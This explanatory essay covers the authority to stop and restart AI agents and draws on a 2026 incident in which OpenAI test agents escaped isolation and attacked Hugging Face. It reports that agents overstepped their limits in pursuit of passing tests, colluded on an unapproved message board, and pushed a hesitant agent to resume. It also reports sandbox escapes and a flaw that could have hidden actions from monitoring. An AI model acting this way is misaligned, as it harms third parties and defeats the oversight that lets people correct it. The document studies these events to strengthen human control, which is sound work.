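Two of the most informative stops are too recent to appear in Perez's copy of the catalogue. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The test measured how well the agents could exploit software flaws, and OpenAI meant them to work separately in an isolated environment. Perez cites a later investigation, which found that about 1,200 agents had communicated and that 700 of them had joined the attack. They were mainly looking for ways to pass their test.

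The timeline below comes mostly from OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The first entry comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | Who noticed what | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unapproved message board, and agents reaching the internet | Leaders handling the July incident don't know how significant this is |
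| 27 June | OpenAI staff trace a security alert to the test | On-call staff advise that there is no need to stop it |
| 5 July | OpenAI investigates an outage and finds that agents have compromised a shared service | Takes the service offline and rebuilds it; tests resume on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face detects an intruder | Removes it and replaces the stolen credentials |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing which model was behind it | Says it has told law enforcement |
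| 19 July | OpenAI receives another alert at 12:03 UTC | Begins stopping the test runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack | Tells Hugging Face and blocks the test entirely |
| 25 July | | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |

Hugging Face could act without permission and without knowing who owned the agents, because they were on its own servers. OpenAI dates the first leak of Hugging Face's internal credentials to early on 11 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction, which puts the last recovered action at 14:14 UTC on 13 July. The intrusion therefore lasted about two and a half days.

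It is less clear how much of that time passed before Hugging Face noticed the attack. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. If the attack ended on Monday 13 July, Hugging Face detected it on Saturday. But the company wrote that Thursday that it had detected the attack "earlier this week". It has since improved its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that it lost some time because of the weekend.

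Hugging Face also had trouble investigating the attack. It first tried to analyse it with commercial AI models, but their safeguards against attackers blocked the requests because the requests contained real attack commands. It had to use a model it could run on its own machines. OpenAI, by contrast, had switched off the equivalent safeguards on the agents for the test.

Removing the agents protected Hugging Face but did not halt them. They kept running at OpenAI for another six days and turned to OpenAI's own systems. In the invoice case, this would be like a bank refusing the payments while the agent keeps trying to send them.

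### What OpenAI could have stopped

OpenAI had the means and the right to end the test on 27 June, more than three weeks before it did. An alert about suspicious activity may not seem remarkable in a test that asks agents to attack software, and Hugging Face had not yet been harmed. OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. But ending that run might not have prevented the attack, since OpenAI would probably have started another run.

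The restart on 7 July looks like the more serious mistake. OpenAI had repaired the flaw it knew about, but the agents got back onto the internet the next day by another route. The leaders handling the incident didn't appreciate what a different team had seen in May. Without knowing that the agents had been helping one another, they couldn't properly judge whether the danger was gone, a judgment the American offshore rules would require before a restart. The company has since said it will clarify who may pause such activity and who may approve restarting it.

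On 19 July, the first stops came more than five and a half hours after the alert, and in that time the agents gained further access to OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving that family of models. It then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July, so even the company that had built the agents took ten days from the alert to stop every copy.

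A program might have acted sooner. OpenAI later ran the automatic review system from its products on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. The company did this check itself, with hindsight, and a flag doesn't stop an agent unless a person or program responds to it. Still, part of the problem was that OpenAI had a relevant safeguard and wasn't using it during the test.

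The agents rarely gave up on their own, even on tasks that seemed impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Giving agents a way to hand over impossible tasks helped in Chen and colleagues' tests and might have helped here too.

One agent paused because it doubted it had permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. OpenAI presents this as an example of how agents could manipulate one another. An agent's own decision to stop is a weak safeguard if it will resume on the orders of another agent, which has no authority to restart it.

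### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A month earlier, the US government had stopped two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, before anyone had shown that they had done harm. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, was available only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from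 everyone, which Bloomberg Government reported the next day.

The government apparently acted because somebody had shown it a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. The company had received only verbal evidence, and argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt the release of new frontier models. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent legal process.

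Outsiders have little basis for judging whether the stop was justified, because the government has published neither the order nor any specific security finding. The government may have known more than it disclosed, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in keeping its product on sale. There is also a case for acting on early evidence, as the FAA did when it grounded the 737 MAX, although the FAA could point to two similar crashes.

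The stop was also much broader than the order required. Anthropic couldn't cut off just one group of users, the way a European trading firm can cancel one program's orders, so American customers lost access too. A company whose invoice agent ran on Fable 5 would have lost the model partway through the evening's payments, for reasons unrelated to its invoices. It could have switched to another Anthropic model, since the order covered only two models.

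Restarting took nineteen days. Anthropic trained a classifier to block the bypass the government had seen, and Perez reports that the government validated the fix. Access returned in stages, ending with Fable 5's worldwide return on 1 July. This restart was more careful than OpenAI's in July because someone outside the company checked the repair. But Anthropic's repair was easier to check, because both sides knew which bypass the classifier had to block, while OpenAI's responders didn't yet know the full extent of their problem.

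### Finding whoever controls the agent

The Commerce Department was able to get both models withdrawn quickly because it knew which company controlled them. Hugging Face could see the harm in much more detail, but it didn't know whom to contact.

A telephone number would not have been enough, because Hugging Face, the victim, and OpenAI, which was running the agents, were in touch two days before OpenAI began stopping the tests. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, but neither company recognised the connection between the attack and the tests. They discovered it on 20 July, when OpenAI asked for help cancelling some Hugging Face credentials it had found in its own investigation. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of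 the attack. The name of an OpenAI server had also turned up in Hugging Face's investigation.

Each company had part of the evidence, and they might have halted the agents days earlier if they had compared it sooner. A verifiable label naming an agent's operator would help in ordinary cases, such as when a supplier receives the same payment twice and wants to report it. The label would be less dependable with agents like these, which had already escaped one set of controls and might have removed or forged it.

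Hugging Face was also better placed than most victims, because it had a security team and could disconnect the servers the agents had to use. The child in the kitchen with the overheating oven has neither advantage, and would need a switch on the oven or a quick way to reach somebody who could turn it off.

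## Whom do company rules and laws authorise to stop and restart an agent?

An alert on 27 June 2026 led OpenAI's on-call staff to the test behind the Hugging Face attack, but they decided not to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Under a procedure OpenAI has since adopted for serious alerts, staff are supposed to stop the work if they can't decide whether an alert is real.

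### OpenAI's thirty-minute rule

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a company post of 18 August, describes how an alert now leads to a pause:

1. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, that it produces, and pass possible problems to more thorough automated investigators.
2. The investigators examine the agent's actions and whatever reasoning is available for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.
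3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system surfaces the activity.
4. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams.
5. If those teams can't conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The last step matters most, because an engineer must now stop the agent unless she is sure there is no danger, rather than wait until she is sure there is. The two half-hours can still add up to an hour, in which the invoice agent would send 720 payments worth £288,000. That is much faster than OpenAI's response on 19 July, when more than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first stops. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, OpenAI estimates, with hindsight, that its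 current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The post doesn't say which of the three teams prevails if, for example, the research team wants its results and the security team wants to disconnect everything. American offshore rules avoid this problem by giving one person the final say on each facility.

The monitoring covers training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Since 7 August it has also covered all other tool use by Astra, a more capable model. OpenAI previously concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and didn't monitor every run that used tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, so a company with less money might be tempted to monitor less.

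OpenAI's goal for severe cases is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures", as quoted by Axios. An incident on 20 September showed how an automatic stop can go wrong. According to OpenAI's account in Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026), an internal model trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog got past a weak internet filter and consulted an outside chatbot, which its task didn't allow.

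The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run continued for about two and a half more hours. OpenAI found that an automatic stop it had expected hadn't happened, which confused staff. If the alert had the highest priority, staff should have paused the run about two hours sooner.

The machine and a person both detected the problem quickly, but each part of the system probably relied on another to end the run. This is another case of diffusion of responsibility, here between people and software. OpenAI added two independent blocks against that kind of internet access. Requiring the reviewer to check that the run has ended would also help, since an automatic stop that fails without alerting anyone may be worse than a manual one.

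### Anthropic stops first and asks afterwards

In its testing environments, Anthropic lets a classifier stop an agent without waiting for a human. The company published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* on 31 August 2026, after incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It built the classifier to detect a model that aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape, or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task, and alerts a human.

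The action stops without anyone having to answer a pager. This design suits a test because a mistaken stop usually means only repeating the run, whereas stopping a customer's database migration could leave a shop closed all night.

Anthropic put a similar classifier into higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated workplaces where a model trains. It modified this version so that training wouldn't give the model an incentive to evade monitoring. The robot that learned to avoid going outside in the rain had a similar problem.

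A stop that depends on detection can fail if the monitoring system misses an attack. Axios reports that Anthropic tested an earlier monitoring system against 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. Twenty of the attacks went undetected in all ten trials, and the system caught only eight every time. The test concerned sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, so it doesn't measure the new classifier, but it is a good reason not to rely on a classifier to trigger a stop.

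People can also dismiss a correct alert. During a separate effort to remove faulty training environments, Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes treated genuine problems as false positives. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. OpenAI's requirement that staff determine "conclusively" that an alert is false should help, though much depends on what they accept as conclusive, especially when an alert arrives in the middle of the night.

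Google DeepMind has published less about runs already in progress. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recognises that a misaligned model might interfere with people's ability to shut it down, but it relies mainly on evaluating models and reviewing the safety case before a release or a large internal deployment. It sets no deadline like OpenAI's for responding to an alert.

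OpenAI and Anthropic both describe their procedures for halting runs in posts, which commit them to less than a framework would. A framework is the document in which a company sets out how it will assess and limit the dangers of its most capable models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but a company could probably drop a procedure it had described only in a post without breaking that law. OpenAI promises to bring its new safeguards together in its Preparedness Framework, but had not yet done so in August. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* applies the company's risk assessments to released models and, for the risk that a model circumvents oversight, to some internal models.

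### Employees, boards and outside evaluators

OpenAI's 30-minute rule gives authority to the teams that the system pages, while executives make larger decisions. Under the company's first framework, published in 2023 and since replaced, leadership decided on safety recommendations and the board could reverse those decisions. The blogger thezvi, who quotes that framework in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the board's power but asked how anyone would ensure that it worked in practice. A board seems unlikely to be able to use it within 30 minutes.

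Neither OpenAI's post nor Anthropic's gives ordinary employees the authority to halt a run. An engineer can presumably end her own experiment, but if she sees a colleague's agents reaching the internet, she is in the same position as the accounts clerk. The painter on the offshore platform has a much clearer right to stop other people's work than she does.

California's frontier AI law bars retaliation against employees who assess or manage critical safety risks when they report a danger, and requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel for reports. The company must update the person who made the report at least monthly, which is too slow to help when an agent may finish its work in an hour. Similarly, refinery workers in the state can recommend a shutdown, but only an operator may order it.

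Outside evaluators may halt some tests. Anthropic asks organisations that test its models with reduced cyber safeguards to monitor each run continuously. If a run leaves its declared scope, the monitor should alert a human and end the exercise. The evaluator is also able to end it, because it operates the test environment.

Evaluators inside a laboratory have less control. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the Hugging Face attack. The attack had ended weeks earlier, so they could examine what the agents had done but could not stop them.

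In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in the laboratories, and OpenAI's Sam Altman committed to the arrangement. Perez objects that such proposals address the pace of development but not how to stop a system already in operation. An embedded evaluator might notice a fault that staff had missed or chosen to ignore, but would still have to persuade the company to act unless the agreement also included the right to order a temporary pause.

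### Stops in customers' agents

The developer can also stop an agent that a customer is using. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the released model comes with monitoring that automatically stops potentially unauthorised activity. Users of ChatGPT, or of OpenAI's programming agent Codex, may then have to review the action before the task continues. If a customer has connected their own program to the model, the task simply stops.

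OpenAI warns that the monitor may interrupt legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks. If the company ran an overnight invoice agent through ChatGPT, the review would return the decision to a person, who might be asleep.

The documentation for programmers contains exceptions that a finance manager could easily miss. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* says that some requests through one of the company's interfaces can produce alerts but no automatic stop. This monitoring doesn't cover requests through another interface, Chat Completions, although other safety checks apply. Setting up an alert doesn't turn on automatic stopping. Two companies using the same model for the same work could therefore have different protection because their programmers connected to it differently.

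When OpenAI blocks a request, the customer's program receives an error and must stop sending further actions. If the invoice program had already queued twenty payments and ignored the error, the bank would receive all twenty.

A deployer can buy a more complete control. Axios describes an "Agent Kill Switch" from MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, that lets an operator halt one request, a session, an agent, or everything under a company's account. It also blocks the credentials the agent needs. Salesforce claims the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but Salesforce is selling the product. The buyer still has to decide who the operator is, and the switch is of little use if that person can't be reached.

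### The EU's three powers

The EU's AI Act divides the authority to stop an agent among the provider (the Act's term for the developer), the deployer and public authorities. The table lists three of its provisions.

| Provision | Who acts | What they must or may do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14(4)(e) | The provider builds the stop, and the deployer's overseer uses it | Interrupt a high-risk system | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
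| Article 26(5) | The deployer | Suspend use of a high-risk system that may present a risk | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Article 93(1)(c) | The European Commission | Ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | 2 August 2026 |

The first two provisions were also due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July that amendments had postponed the high-risk duties to two new dates. The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and the later one is for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts.

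Article 14 requires the provider to let the people overseeing a system interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The deployer chooses those people, and another paragraph of Article 26 requires the deployer to give them the necessary competence, training and authority. This is sensible, because the people who can stop the system also have permission to do so. But these rules don't give a stop button to a bystander or to someone whose job application the system is rejecting.

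Under Article 26(5) of the EU AI Act, a deployer that has reason to consider that a system may present a risk, even when used as instructed, must inform the provider or distributor and the national authority without undue delay, and "shall suspend the use of that system". The deployer therefore can't keep the system running while it waits for the provider's opinion. The Act places this duty on the organisation and leaves it to decide which employee can suspend the system, including outside office hours.

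National authorities can order a provider or deployer to correct a high-risk system, withdraw it from the market or recall it, and normally allow at most 15 working days to comply. That deadline is reasonable for a defective product, but an agent that is deleting files needs to be stopped much sooner.

Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider of the general-purpose models on which companies build agents to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". A provider that fails to comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before making a request. The power therefore suits a model with a persistent defect, but it wouldn't have helped Hugging Face over a weekend.

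Most of these rules don't apply to the invoice agent. Paying suppliers isn't on the list of high-risk uses, so Articles 14 and 26(5) wouldn't require the company to have a stop button or to suspend the agent when the clerk finds the duplicates. Article 93 could apply to the underlying model, but the Commission wouldn't recall a model over one company's invoices.

### How little other laws say

Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None fully explained how to coordinate an interruption, what to preserve, or when operation may resume. These missing details are a stronger finding than the count, since one European regulation applies across 27 countries while some of the other documents may bind nobody. A law can require an "emergency shutdown", as a Korean statute does,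 and still leave the operator to work out who may order it.

American states mostly require companies to report, assess or disclose risks. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but the governor vetoed it.

The federal government has no general law for stopping AI either. An executive order of June 2026 recognised the risks of frontier models and agents but, according to Perez, didn't say who may order a company to halt a deployment. It also expressly didn't authorise mandatory government approval of new models. A week later, the Commerce Department used export controls, which govern foreigners' access to technology, against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That summer, OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 under protest at the government's request, under voluntary agreements.

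U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a House bill introduced on 23 July, would give the Secretary of Homeland Security a more direct power to order the slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to maintain the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). A developer could face penalties of up to $20 million per violation, as reported in Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*.

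The bill is not law. Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) lists it as under deliberation since the day it was introduced, and Perez wrote in early October that Congress had enacted no federal regime for stopping AI.

At the invoice company, different people had the capacity to stop the agent, the authority to stop it and the knowledge that something was wrong. The bill would require the developer to provide the capacity and would give a minister the authority. Whoever saw the danger would still have to inform the Secretary, who would then have to consult two other officials. The option of a slowdown is useful because it gives people more time to find out what is wrong. The bill would not change who has stop authority for smaller harms.

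Perez proposes going further by requiring companies to maintain the capacity to stop an agent at every site where someone could halt it. In an emergency, authorities could order an interruption at the infrastructure layer, such as the servers. Supervisors and independent evaluators would have an enforceable right to the evidence they need to decide on a stop. Under such a rule, a cloud provider could halt an agent whose owner nobody can find. It could also disconnect many innocent customers on bad evidence, so the right to the evidence seems as important as the power to stop an agent.

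### Firefighters and driverless cars

Driverless cars have forced California to consider people who encounter the cars but aren't using them. For example, a firefighter who finds a stopped robotaxi blocking the entrance to a burning building has no account with the company, and she may need the car to move.

Since 1 July 2026, state law has required companies that run driverless cars to maintain a dedicated phone line for emergency responders and to fit each car with a two-way voice link to remote staff. Department of Motor Vehicles rules require a response within 30 seconds. Emergency officials can also send an electronic message marking an area, and the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid it within two minutes.

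These deadlines are much clearer than anything in the AI Act, and they address the slow hotline response during San Francisco's power cut. But the company has two minutes to send an instruction, and a stuck car can't carry it out. The department therefore also requires companies to give first responders a way to override the car manually.

A police officer at the scene could also use a voice link to tell remote staff that someone is trapped under the car, so that they keep it still. In the Cruise crash, the car began to pull over almost at once, so a call would have come too late and only better software could have helped.

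The California rules give these powers to emergency services. A pedestrian who sees the same danger has to phone the emergency services or contact the company, and then convince someone that the danger is real. It is reasonable not to let every passer-by drive a robotaxi away, but a button that only connected pedestrians to remote staff would carry less risk, like the passenger alarm on the London Underground.

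### Who lets the work resume

When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, the government checked the repair before the models returned in stages. Perez describes this return as conditioned on evidence. No AI law required the arrangement, so the parties improvised it. The government hasn't published its order, so another company can't tell from it what evidence it would need to bring back a withdrawn model.

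The companies themselves decided when to pause and restart training. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some research immediately and then decided case by case what could safely resume. It prioritised safety and alignment work when moving projects to more secure environments. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. It restarted its largest planned run on 28 August under new safety and security requirements, but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold.

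Resuming in stages means fewer agents are running if someone discovers that the repair is faulty. Anthropic did something similar when it restarted most of its paused training but held back some high-risk environments pending human review and others pending an updated classifier.

Anthropic had used an even stricter method in April, when it stopped all changes to its production training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of them for faults, and each of these had to be repaired and pass a new review before it could be used in another training run. A company that halts an agent could similarly test each tool and permission before restoring it, instead of restoring everything once the original fault is gone.

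OpenAI's second pause began after the incident of 20 September. Before restarting, the company had teams of its own agents attack the research environments, using code and hints from researchers. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's account that agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI made repairs, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October.

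This was a serious test, and the restart was much better prepared than the one on 7 July. But OpenAI set the test, judged the result and announced the restart only on 23 October, 22 days after it happened, so nobody outside the company could have used the announcement to object in time. Exame points out that OpenAI itself concluded that the protections were sufficient, and OpenAI accepts that future models may find other gaps.

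The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a separate review in which METR and Redwood Research found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but they said they hadn't verified the fixes. The offshore rules don't require outside verification, but they make one known person answerable for the restart. Neither laboratory names such a person in its public accounts.

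Commercial pressure makes a named decision-maker more important. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), argues that laboratories should take as long as they need to meet reasonable safety standards. Axios adds that there is no assurance that OpenAI or Anthropic will do so. A company that sets its conditions for restarting while the system is still stopped can at least check the restart against them, whereas one that sets them afterwards may decide that whatever it has already fixed was enough.

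European law leaves deployers much the same choice. Article 26(5) specifies when a deployer must suspend a high-risk system and whom it must inform, but not what it must establish before using the system again. Unless an authority steps in, a company that suspended its agent on Friday could decide for itself on Monday that the risk had gone. The company would be wise to give that decision to somebody other than the manager waiting for the agent's work.

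## If nobody answers, should the agent stop or carry on?

At nine one evening the invoice agent finds a £400 bill that looks like a duplicate and messages the finance manager to ask whether to pay it. She is at dinner and doesn't reply. The company may have decided who can stop the agent and who can restart it, but none of those people is paying attention. The agent still has to pay the bill, hold it or end the run. The agent's designers have already made that choice, perhaps without noticing, because the program will do something when no reply comes.

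### Two defaults

An agent has two defaults, and a company can easily set one and overlook the other. The first determines whether the agent asks before acting during ordinary work (approval before action) or acts until someone stops it (monitoring with a veto). The second determines whether it stops or carries on when nobody answers.

| | Silence means stop | Silence means carry on |
|---|---|---|
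| Agent asks first | The payment waits until the manager answers | The payment goes out at a deadline unless she objects |
| Agent acts until stopped | The agent works only while somebody keeps confirming that they are there | The agent works until somebody halts it |

If a program treats a payment request as approved after an hour without a reply, it can send the money while the manager who insists on approving payments is out at dinner. She may assume that no money leaves the account without her approval.

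People who can decide in advance what an agent may do mostly put off the decision. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the user's request. One group approved every action, and another saw only the actions that a model referred to them. A third group set a rule in advance for each kind of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Choosing "ask" is a reasonable way to keep one's options open, but users who do so also need a rule for when they can't answer, for example because they are asleep.

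### When asking is worth the trouble

The following model is an original illustration with invented figures. Suppose the invoice agent receives an email asking it to change a supplier's bank details. The email may be genuine, or it may come from a fraudster who wants the supplier's money. Let

- p be the chance that the change is harmful
- L be the loss if it goes through
- C be the cost of asking a person first
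- a be the chance that this approver catches a harmful change
- m be the chance that somebody monitoring the agent halts a harmful change in time.

expected cost of asking first = C + p(1 − a)L

expected cost of acting until stopped = p(1 − m)L

Asking first is therefore cheaper when

p(a − m)L > C.

If p = 0.01, L = £10,000, C = £5, a = 0.9 and m = 0.3, the left side is 0.01 × 0.6 × 10,000 = £60. This is the expected loss that asking prevents, and asking costs only £5, so the agent should ask. Now suppose p and L stay the same, but the manager has answered so many requests that she approves them out of habit and catches only 32% of harmful changes. The left side falls to 0.01 × 0.02 × 10,000 = £2, which is less than the £5 cost of asking, so the company would do better to rely on the monitor.

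Measured values of a vary widely. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In Yan's study, people who approved every action blocked 59.6% of those that went too far. They made only 18 decisions, and more than a third of the requests deserved a refusal, which probably kept them alert. Among the actions that went too far, they blocked a public post about the user's travels 79% of the time, but a phone call to confirm a flight only 12% of the time.

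Yan's figures also help estimate C. This group spent about 142 seconds on the 18 decisions, or eight seconds each, which is about 7p of their time at £30 an hour. Most of a £5 cost would therefore have to come from interrupting someone's work or waiting for the answer. Mistaken refusals add to the cost, and the same group refused about 6% of the actions the task required. If refusing a genuine change of bank details costs £100 in arguments with the supplier, these mistakes add an average of nearly £6 to the cost of each question.

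A more important weakness is that the model treats asking and monitoring as alternatives. If somebody still monitors the changes the manager has approved, and catches 30% of the harmful ones she missed, even a manager who catches 32% saves 0.01 × 0.32 × 0.7 × 10,000 = £22.40 per question, which makes asking worth the £5. But the saving depends on whether the approver and the monitor miss the same harmful changes. Anthropic's testers added only 0.57 percentage points to what the classifier blocked, which at the same p and L is worth about £0.57 per question.

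Two published rules make different assumptions about the person who answers. In *Act or Escalate?* (2026), an agent asks whenever its confidence is below 1 − (cost of the person's labour ÷ cost of an error). With costs of £5 and £10,000, it would ask unless it was more than 99.95% sure. This rule assumes that the person is always right. Under the model above, with a = 0.32 and m = 0.3, the agent would ask only when it was less than 97.5% sure.

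*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) considers an agent that can hand its task to a more capable model, and accounts for how reliable that helper is. At the last step, if the helper is right 90% of the time, an agent that is 95% sure should finish the job itself, even if asking for help carries no penalty. The confidence the agent needs to act alone is much lower here than when a manager can only refuse a change, because the helper's answer replaces the agent's. Such a manager can be useful without being better than the agent, as long as she seldom refuses a good change.

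Asking less often is probably the most promising way to raise *a*. Suppose the company makes 1,000 changes of bank details, 10 of them fraudulent, and can identify the 100 riskiest, which include eight of the frauds. The table assumes that an approver who sees only those 100 stays attentive.

| Policy | Cost of asking | Frauds that succeed, on average | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask, and rely on the monitor | £0 | 7.0 | £70,000 |
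| Ask about all 1,000, with a = 0.32 | £5,000 | 6.8 | £73,000 |
| Ask about the riskiest 100, with a = 0.9, and monitor the rest | £500 | 2.2 | £22,500 |

### When the answer doesn't come

Once the agent has asked, it can't recover the cost of asking. If nobody answers, it should stop when

pL > the cost of stopping there.

The agent should use a higher p than it does for ordinary work, because it had a reason to ask about this action. It also shouldn't count on a monitor, since a manager who isn't reading her messages probably isn't watching the payment log either. The formula therefore no longer includes m.

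If the £400 bill has a 30% chance of being a duplicate, the expected loss from paying it is £120. Holding it overnight might cost £10 in late fees, so the agent should hold it. The agent moving an online shop's database may have reason to continue. Suppose an odd line in the log has a 2% chance of indicating a fault that would cost £20,000. The expected loss from continuing is £400, while stopping at once would leave the shop closed all night and lose £3,000 in sales. The agent should continue until it can reopen the shop safely and then stop, because stopping at that point would cost very little.

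Stopping also costs more the longer it lasts. If late fees on the £400 bill were £10 a day, they would exceed the expected £120 loss after twelve days. A hold therefore needs a date by which the question goes to a second person. Otherwise, the supplier may go unpaid because nobody answered.

Meanwhile, the agent can look for the answer itself. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) analyses an agent that lacks one requirement and can search for it or ask a busy person. It compares the cost of another search with the chance that the search will succeed and save the rest of the wait. In one worked example, while the person is unavailable, the agent keeps searching until five searches have failed. The invoice agent could similarly check whether the warehouse received two deliveries, if this only involves reading records.

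### The case for stopping

The main argument for stopping is that some harm is permanent. If the agent wrongly holds a payment, someone can make it in the morning, but the company may never recover money sent to a fraudster. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends explicit human confirmation before an agent sends an email, deletes a file or makes a purchase. The best reply is that delay can also cause permanent harm. During the San Francisco power cut, a waiting Waymo car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. This is a good objection to stopping in every case, but it doesn't justify letting an agent pay doubtful bills at night, because those bills can wait.

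Monitors are also unreliable. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. An approver can be just as unreliable as a monitor, since she is often the same tired person. This weakens the case for asking for approval, but not the case for stopping when nobody answers, because holding a payment doesn't depend on anybody's attention.

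Finally, restarting an agent is often easy and costs less than restarting a refinery. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* describes an agent that pauses a long task, notifies a person by email, and resumes when the person approves. But by the time the person replies, the supplier may have cancelled the bill, or the clerk may have paid it by hand. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) also cites research on "approval laundering", in which the action a user approves can differ from the one the system carries out. The program should therefore store the exact payment details with the approval request, and check that the payment is still due before sending it.

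A hold must also cover other ways of doing the same thing. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents look for other ways to proceed after a user refuses permission. If the program holds only the bank transfer, the agent may try to pay the bill with the company's credit card.

### The case for carrying on

Stopping can itself be dangerous. On 5 July 2013, a railway engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. Perez recounts that the engineer set too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to supply them with air. That night, firefighters responding to a fire in the lead locomotive shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure leaked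 away, and the train rolled into the town, derailed and caught fire, killing 47 people.

The firefighters had good reason to shut down a burning engine. The danger arose because the parked train needed that engine to keep it still, and regulators responded with rules on securing unattended trains. Stopping an agent can create a similar problem. If the agent renews a security certificate every night, stopping it may leave the company's website unavailable a few days later. The sensible response is to identify in advance what depends on the agent and have it stop at a point where nothing does, rather than let it run until morning regardless.

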